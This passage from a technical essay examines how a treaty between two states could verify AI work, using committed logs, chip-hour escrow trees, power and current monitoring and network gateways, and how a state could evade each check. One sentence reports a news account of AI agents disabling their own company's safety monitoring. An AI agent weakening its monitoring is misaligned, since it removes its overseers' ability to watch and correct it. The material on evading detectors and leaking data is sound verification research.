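Cankaya's draft proposes an agreed fault rate to limit what B can leak through deliberate faults. A higher rate would give the two sides grounds for suspicion. But if a fault ends the challenge, A can also use the allowed faults to refuse challenges. A 1% fault rate would give A 30 chances a month to prevent a verdict.

A tighter allowance does not solve the problem. Suppose equipment faults cause an honest A to fail 0.1% of challenges, or about three a month. With an allowance of eight faults a month, an honest A would exceed the limit only about once in 22 years. A dishonest A that faked a fault for every violating entry would have about six faults a month and would stay within the limit in 85% of months.

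The agreement should therefore count the fault but keep the challenge open. The clusters would rerun the challenge until it produced a verdict, so A would gain only a delay. If faults were independent, some entry among the 3,000 would fail twice in a row about once in 28 years. But real faults often repeat, because a file that crashes a program once will probably crash it again. A second failure should therefore start the same series of increasingly intrusive checks as a failed rerun.

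The allowance also limits how much B can steal. B's equipment could leak a 256-bit key in nine months with 30 faults a month, but would need 32 months with eight. A could protect a key that appears in many challenges by replacing it well before the whole key could leak.

### The case for publishing almost all AI research

Quotas matter only if A has good reason to keep its work secret. AI 2040, a scenario about how the United States and China might slow AI development together, includes a transparency plan that would remove most of that secrecy. Under the plan's preferred option, "total research transparency", the public could immediately see almost all AI algorithms, experiments and training runs. Model weights, some training data and a few other sensitive details would stay secret.

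Data centres for AI research would send out no more than about one megabyte a second, and a public database would hold a copy of everything that left. The limit would slow the theft of model weights, but it would not keep logs private, since A's log of 1,000,000 entries, at 10 kilobytes each, could leave in less than three hours. Sending out a one-terabyte model would take 12 days and use the entire connection, so the plan treats the limit as only one layer of defence.

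The plan's writers give rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | What people outside would learn | Estimated leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports approved by both sides, with some parts removed | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, because researchers and auditors stay inside | About 14% |

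These estimates come from people who say they are not security experts and would welcome forecasts from those who are. If the estimates are roughly right, challenge openings are a minor source of leaks. B would read 0.3% of A's sensitive entries each month, while researchers who travel in and out of a facility could carry away much more in memory. However, the percentages for these two kinds of leak measure different things, and one log entry could contain the decisive idea.

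The writers accept the larger leak because they fear poor regulation more than secret projects. Governments would have to decide which algorithms and research directions are too dangerous. If only AI companies had the evidence, officials would have to take advice from people with a financial interest in the answer. With open research, outside scientists could find mistakes, and more of them could work on making the newest models safe. A company would also have less reason to race for a better algorithm if competitors could copy it immediately.

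Publication would also make cheating riskier, because A could study how a small team of auditors works and try to outwit it, but could hardly predict every analysis the public might run on its records. By contrast, B's 3,000 random openings would leave 99.7% of the log unread.

The plan's criticism of algorithmic security also applies to sealed openings. So little information leaves the facility that outsiders cannot meaningfully oversee the work. B might learn from a verdict that A has followed the agreed rules, but other scientists would lack the evidence to judge whether those rules are adequate.

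The writers expect opposition from leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch. They also concede that companies might avoid safety research that could publicly embarrass them. The larger risk is that a state with a hidden data centre could use the published algorithms there. Their main answer is to limit how many new algorithms anyone develops, which also requires verification.

Some work would remain private even under this plan. Everyday AI services would run in separate data centres that could use only approved models, and some lower-risk uses could leave no stored records. A state might try to hide forbidden research in these centres. The public research database would not expose it, so B would need a way to check the centres without reading everyone's private data.

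## Whether the log is complete and true

State A could answer every challenge correctly and still hide a forbidden project if it never logged the project or logged it as something else. The commitment stops A from changing an entry later, but it doesn't reveal jobs A left out, and a false entry matches its hash as well as a true one. State B's 95% chance of catching a violation with 3,000 openings holds only if the 1,000 violating entries are in the log and describe what A really did.

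| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting roots | A sends B one root and a third state another | Witnesses compare the roots and sign them too |
| Omission | A trains a forbidden model and logs nothing | A has to account for every chip and hour, and its total has to match outside measurements |
| False entry | A logs the training run as "billing software" | B's own devices record the traffic, and trusted computers rerun the jobs |

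### Witnesses for the roots

If B is the only verifier, A gains nothing from signing two different roots for the same hour, because every opening has to match the root B holds. A can gain from it when several states are checking. Suppose State C has seen a new computing hall by satellite and B has not. A could send C the root of a log that includes the hall's jobs and send B the root of a log that leaves them out.

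Two different roots for the same hour, both signed by A, would prove that A had cheated, but someone has to compare them. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) points out that a log's users cannot detect the difference unless they learn about each other's roots from someone other than the log's operator. It gives this job to witnesses and tries to minimize the storage, computing and time online they need.

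A witness for A's log would receive each new root with a consistency proof, check that the new tree extends the last one it signed, and then sign the root. B and C would accept only roots that enough witnesses had signed. If a root needs signatures from seven of ten witnesses, two conflicting roots would need 14 signatures, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both. A could not get both roots accepted with only three corrupt witnesses.

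Tolerating f corrupt witnesses generally takes a total of 3f + 1. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) argues that this is practical even for large groups. With more than 3,000 witnesses, up to 1,000 could conspire and still be unable to rewrite a log's history. A treaty would need far fewer witnesses, and each would have to store only A's latest root and entry count. A month of hourly consistency proofs comes to less than half a megabyte. Since the proofs reveal nothing about the entries except how many there are, a university in a neutral country could serve as a witness.

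A could also record its roots in a second log that somebody else runs. In *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017), a monitor downloads all of the first log's entries, recalculates its roots, and compares them with the roots in the second. The second log's operator cannot frame the first log's operator, because it cannot forge that operator's signature, but the scheme offers no security if the two collude. B does not have A's entries, so it could not recalculate the roots and would have to check consistency proofs instead.

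### A leaf for every place on the map

Witnesses ensure that everyone sees the same log, but A could still have left a job out of every copy. B cannot challenge an omitted job, because it challenges entries by number (entry 553,120, for example) and the omitted job has no number.

Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty with secret sites. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, proposed that states commit to their warhead inventories long before they reveal them. Two years later, Philippe and colleagues extended the idea to a whole country, North Korea, in a way that also covers the places where there is nothing to declare:

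1. North Korea lays a grid over the map, from 37.5 to 43.5 degrees north and from 124 to 131 degrees east. The points are one minute of arc apart, or about 1.9 kilometres north to south and 1.4 kilometres east to west. This gives 420 columns and 360 rows, or 151,200 map squares.
2. Each square gets its own leaf in a Merkle tree. Its column and row, written as binary numbers of nine digits each, form an 18-digit path from the root to the leaf. Column 420 and row 360, for example, give 110100100 101101000.
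3. North Korea fills in every leaf. For the 100 to 200 squares that probably contain a site, the leaf describes the site. For all the others, it states that there is none.
4. North Korea hands over only the root, which its diplomats could bring to the talks on a piece of paper.

Suppose the United States later suspects a valley. It names the coordinates, which correspond to exactly one leaf, and North Korea opens that leaf without revealing anything about the other squares. If the leaf describes a site, the two sides plan an inspection for a later stage of the talks. If the leaf is empty, a special inspection has to show that nothing forbidden is happening there.

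If North Korea had given an ordinary list of sites, it could say that it had overlooked the valley or not yet declared it. But because every square has a leaf, it has already stated that the valley is empty, and inspectors who find a missile base there have caught it in a lie. North Korea does not know which places the United States will ask about, so it has good reason to declare everything at the start.

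However, the escrow does not show where a site is hidden. If North Korea hid a single site, a random check of 1,000 squares would have less than a 1% chance of including it. The United States would need satellite images or an informant to know where to look.

### A leaf for every chip and hour

The author's own adaptation to data centres replaces the map with a timetable that has a row for every chip and a column for every hour. For A's 100,000 chips, the tree has 72,000,000 leaves a month, one for each chip-hour. Each leaf gives the number of the log entry for the job that used the chip in that hour, or records that the chip was idle.

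Numbering the hours takes 10 bits and numbering the chips takes 17, so the tree has 27 levels and an inclusion proof takes 864 bytes. The salts take up 2.3 gigabytes a month, and a laptop could calculate all the hashes in a few minutes. If the hour comes first in the path, each hour has its own branch of 100,000 leaves, and A can commit to that branch as soon as the hour ends.

B then challenges a chip and an hour instead of an entry, for example chip 48,211 between 15:00 and 16:00 on 17 March. A opens the leaf for that chip and hour, and the log entry it names. Suppose A ran ten forbidden jobs that together used 720,000 chip-hours, or 1% of the total, and logged none of them. B could never find them by drawing entries from the log, even if it weighted the draw by chip-hours, because the jobs have no entries. But the timetable has a place for every chip-hour, whether or not A logged any work,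 so 300 random draws from it would have a 95% chance of hitting at least one that the forbidden jobs used.

A would have to lie about those chip-hours in advance. If it marked them as idle, a sensor on the power supply could contradict it. If it assigned them to a lawful job, the job's leaf count would no longer match its size, because a job that used 512 chips for 36 hours should fill about 18,432 leaves and no more. The whole timetable is only a few gigabytes, so the computers in the auditing environment could check every job this way instead of just a sample. A could still overstate its lawful jobs in both the log and the timetable, so B would also need accurate reruns.

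The timetable works less well for agents. A chip that serves a language model may handle thousands of requests in an hour, so its leaf could name only the serving job as a whole. A could then omit one agent's actions and still account for every chip-hour. B would have to find such gaps by comparing the agent records with the model's traffic.

### Adding up the chip-hours

B also needs to know that A's declared jobs add up to a plausible total. The chip-hour subtotals that B uses to weight its draws already fix that total in the root. Cryptocurrency exchanges use the same kind of tree, with customers' balances in place of chip-hours, to show how much they owe in what is called a proof of liabilities. An insolvent exchange that wants to look solvent has to leave out or reduce some customer's balance. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) explains that this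 customer would notice on asking for an inclusion proof.

For A's log, the formulas are:

```
sum  = left sum + right sum
node = HASH(0x01 ‖ left sum ‖ left node ‖ right sum ‖ right node)
```

The hash has to include both sums separately. Suppose it included only their total, and two neighbouring jobs used 60 and 40 chip-hours. A could publish a total of 60. If B challenged the first job, A would claim that the second had used 0 chip-hours, and if B challenged the second, A would claim that the first had used 20. Either answer adds up to 60, so A could hide 40 chip-hours. When the hash includes both sums, A has to choose both numbers before it knows which job B will challenge.

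Negative numbers would also let A cheat, because one entry of minus 720,000 chip-hours would cancel all ten forbidden jobs. B can reject negative sums if it sees them, but that means every opening reveals 20 subtotals. *TAP* (2022) describes a version that keeps the amounts secret. Its leaves hold commitments that anyone can add together without opening them, and zero-knowledge range proofs guard against negative values.

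Exchanges have an advantage over B because their customers know their own balances. Even so, Mohamed and Karame show that an exchange can cheat with a customer's help. The exchange records Alice's balance as zero, and she agrees not to check it in return for being first in line to withdraw her money. Earlier work argued that an exchange would be caught even if only 0.05% of its customers checked, but that argument assumes customers check at random and independently, and Alice has agreed never to check.

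Every entry in A's log belongs to A, as if all the customers were Alice. Mohamed and Karame propose that customers sign every change to their balances. This might help where A rents chips to foreign companies, but nobody outside A could sign for A's own research. B therefore has to compare the total with something it can measure itself.

### Comparing the total with chips and power

The simplest measurement is a count of the chips. If B's inspectors count 100,000 chips, A has to account for every hour of every chip, including idle time. This stops A from leaving any of those chips out of the log, but A could still hide a second job on a chip it logs. For example, A could run a lawful job at half speed, use the other half of the chip's capacity for forbidden training, and log only the lawful job.

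B could look for this by counting operations instead of hours, but an honest operator's log would not add up exactly either. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that nominally takes 10^25 operations. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, so the run may actually take 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest operator could claim that work it wanted to hide was this kind of recomputation.

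Electricity looks like a better check, because every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A can run its declared work as cheaply as possible while B has to allow for the most expensive honest version, and the difference is free energy for hidden work:

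```
hidden work ≤ (declared work × (highest cost − lowest cost) + overhead slack)
              / lowest cost of hidden work
```

The energy figures are per operation, and the overhead slack is the uncertainty about energy used for cooling and other background needs. Suppose A declares 100 operations, each of which could use between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy. Their total could be anywhere from 80 to 120 units, and A could use that 40-unit gap to hide 80 operations that use 0.5 units each. This would work even with no overhead slack, if the chips had time to run the hidden operations.

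Measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips showed that, in the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is defined for the declared number format, and an A100 can perform 8-bit integer operations twice as fast as the 16-bit operations that A might declare. The 116% figure is a theoretical limit, but a schedule designed to use the expected amount of energy still hid work equal to at least 41% of capacity.

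The limit fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions Kimpson and colleagues considered, where the verifier can rerun the declared work at the chip's observed settings. If that figure held for A's whole data centre, A could still hide the equivalent of 4.2 million chip-hours a month, almost six times what the ten forbidden jobs used.

The pattern of a GPU's supply current over time reveals more than the total. The detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* learned what permitted work looks like on one H200 chip and flagged everything else. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, the tests used a small model, and the operator did not adapt the disguised training to evade this detector.

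The operator can also sabotage the recordings the detector learns from. When 18 five-second stretches of training were mixed into the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the detector no longer detected one training process running alongside inference. It raised no extra false alarms, so B would have had no sign of a problem. B's inspectors therefore have to be sure that nothing else runs while they make the recordings.

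### Traffic that the verifier records itself

Power measurements can distinguish training from inference, but not an agent's lawful coding from forbidden research. To tell those apart, B needs the content of the work from a source that A cannot falsify. The agents should not write the log either. OpenAI's agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring in two recent cases, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

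Cankaya and colleagues would put a gateway device on every connection between the data centre and the outside world. It sits just inside the point where A decrypts incoming traffic, and works as follows:

1. The device overwrites the free fields in packet headers, such as port numbers, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. This makes it harder for A to hide messages in the headers or the timing.
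2. It hashes the contents of the packets in groups of an agreed size, without the headers.
3. It sends B the hashes and nothing else. Both sides record the time when each hash arrives.
4. An optical splitter gives A a copy of every hash. A recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which shows that the device has not sent B anything else.
5. The hashes leave through A's equipment and past another splitter, in the same way as verdicts from the auditing environment.

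A has to remember which requests each hash covers. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token of a model's answer. The first answer has 120 tokens and the second has 70. The first hash therefore covers the whole first answer and tokens 1 to 30 of the second, and the next hash starts at token 31.

If B challenges the first hash, A sends both prompts and both answers to the auditing environment. The computers there run the declared model on the prompts, rebuild the 150 packets and hash them. If the result matches, the declared work accounts for that stretch of traffic.

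If A had logged the redesign of a training algorithm as work on billing software, no conversation about billing would match the hash. A would have to produce the real conversation, and the screening software would read it. Leaving the job out of the log would not help, because B picks from a list of hashes that B's own device made, and every hash on that list needs a logged job that explains it.

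The size of each group is a compromise between the volume of hashes and the work needed to check each one. If the device hashed every packet separately, a data centre with 100,000 chips could produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year. If the device made only one hash a month, checking that hash would mean rerunning a month of work.

### Costs and prototypes

The gateway itself would be cheap. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates the cost of recording traffic at three places:

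| Place | What B could check | Estimated cost, as a share of the data centre's cost |
|---|---|---|
| The connections to the outside world | Instructions, prompts and results | About 0.01% |
| The network between chips and storage | Which data and models the chips load or save | 0.3–0.5% |
| The optical links between groups of chips | Random samples of the calculations themselves | 0.2–1.5% |

The first estimate is $885,000 of hardware for a data centre with 200,000 chips, and allows for 100 times the expected traffic. A's storage would cost more. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that hard drives to store a year of outgoing traffic from 100,000 chips would cost about €22.5 million. They consider this an upper limit because it assumes that A sends every token in a wrapper of about 200 bytes and stores it uncompressed.

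Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated it in software at 39 megabits a second. That is about 8,000 times too slow for the traffic they expect from 100,000 chips, although many devices could share the load. They think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months from parts already on the market. Stock exchanges already use similar devices to record trades.

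Amodo Design has tested the hashing step on real network equipment. A 32-core server could keep up with a 400-gigabit-per-second link if the packets held at least 1,500 bytes, but not if they were much smaller. With 1,500-byte packets, only functions that use a secret key were fast enough. BLAKE3, the only ordinary hash function tested, needed packets of 9,000 bytes. A server for every link would be impractical in a data centre with 10,000 or more links to monitor, so Amodo Design expects that some plans will need specialised chips. It considers the most important open question to be exactly what the device should hash, since A must be able to reproduce it later.

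### Work that never crosses the gateway

A gateway on the outside connections cannot record traffic between chips. It would stop A from taking a forbidden model out of the data centre, but not from training one inside. Recording the internal traffic is harder because there is far more of it. Cankaya notes that Google connects more than 9,000 chips in a single group, and that such a group could complete a frontier training run without sending anything past a tap between groups. Inside many racks, the chips communicate over copper cables, and a simple optical splitter cannot copy that traffic. Recording it would need the manufacturers' cooperation and at least a year of preparation.

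Cankaya answers that A still has to send instructions in and get results out, so a perfect check of the outside connections would be enough in principle. Since no check is perfect, he would tap the storage network next, where B could see the forbidden run load its data and save its model.

### What could leak past the gateway

How much A could smuggle out depends on how exactly the auditing environment can rerun a job. If rounding errors make the rerun differ slightly from the original, the checker has to accept answers that nearly match. A can then encode a hidden message in its choice among the acceptable answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that A could leak about 0.1 bits per token this way. A data centre with 200,000 busy chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

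They consider this the largest remaining weakness in their design. Their main remedy is to make reruns exact, and they point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that gives identical results at any batch size, supposedly with little loss of speed. The gateway might also obscure any message by adding a little random noise to the model's choice of words.

Exact reruns would still allow smaller leaks. A could pretend that a chip had failed mid-answer and use the stopping point as a code. If A faked failures at the normal rate for 200,000 chips, it could send about 1,000 bits a day. Sending the one-terabyte model would take more than 20 million years, but the eleven altered lines of a training schedule might fit into 500 bytes, which A could send in four days. B could watch for unusual failure rates, or the gateway could add its own fake failures to garble the code.

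Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the main remaining risk is hidden computing combined with very short messages, which the gateway cannot deal with alone. B would also have to account for the chips' time. Their design also assumes that data can leave the building only through the gateway. Radio signals, power lines and even heat could carry messages, and the design leaves these to physical monitoring of the site.

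### Data centres that nobody declared

None of these methods applies to a data centre that B does not know about. Such a data centre has no inspectors to count its chips, no gateway and no leaves in the timetable. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden data centres, and for large scattered collections of chips, as a separate task that relies on whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. States could start using these sooner than the technical methods, but nobody knows how well they would work. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

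The map from the nuclear escrow could support that search. A would commit to the number of AI chips in every square of its territory, including the squares with none. At the resolution of the North Korean grid, a country the size of the United States would need roughly four million leaves, far fewer than the timetable for one data centre needs. If an informant then told B about a warehouse full of chips, B could name the square, and A would have to open the count for it, which A had committed to before knowing that anyone suspected the place.
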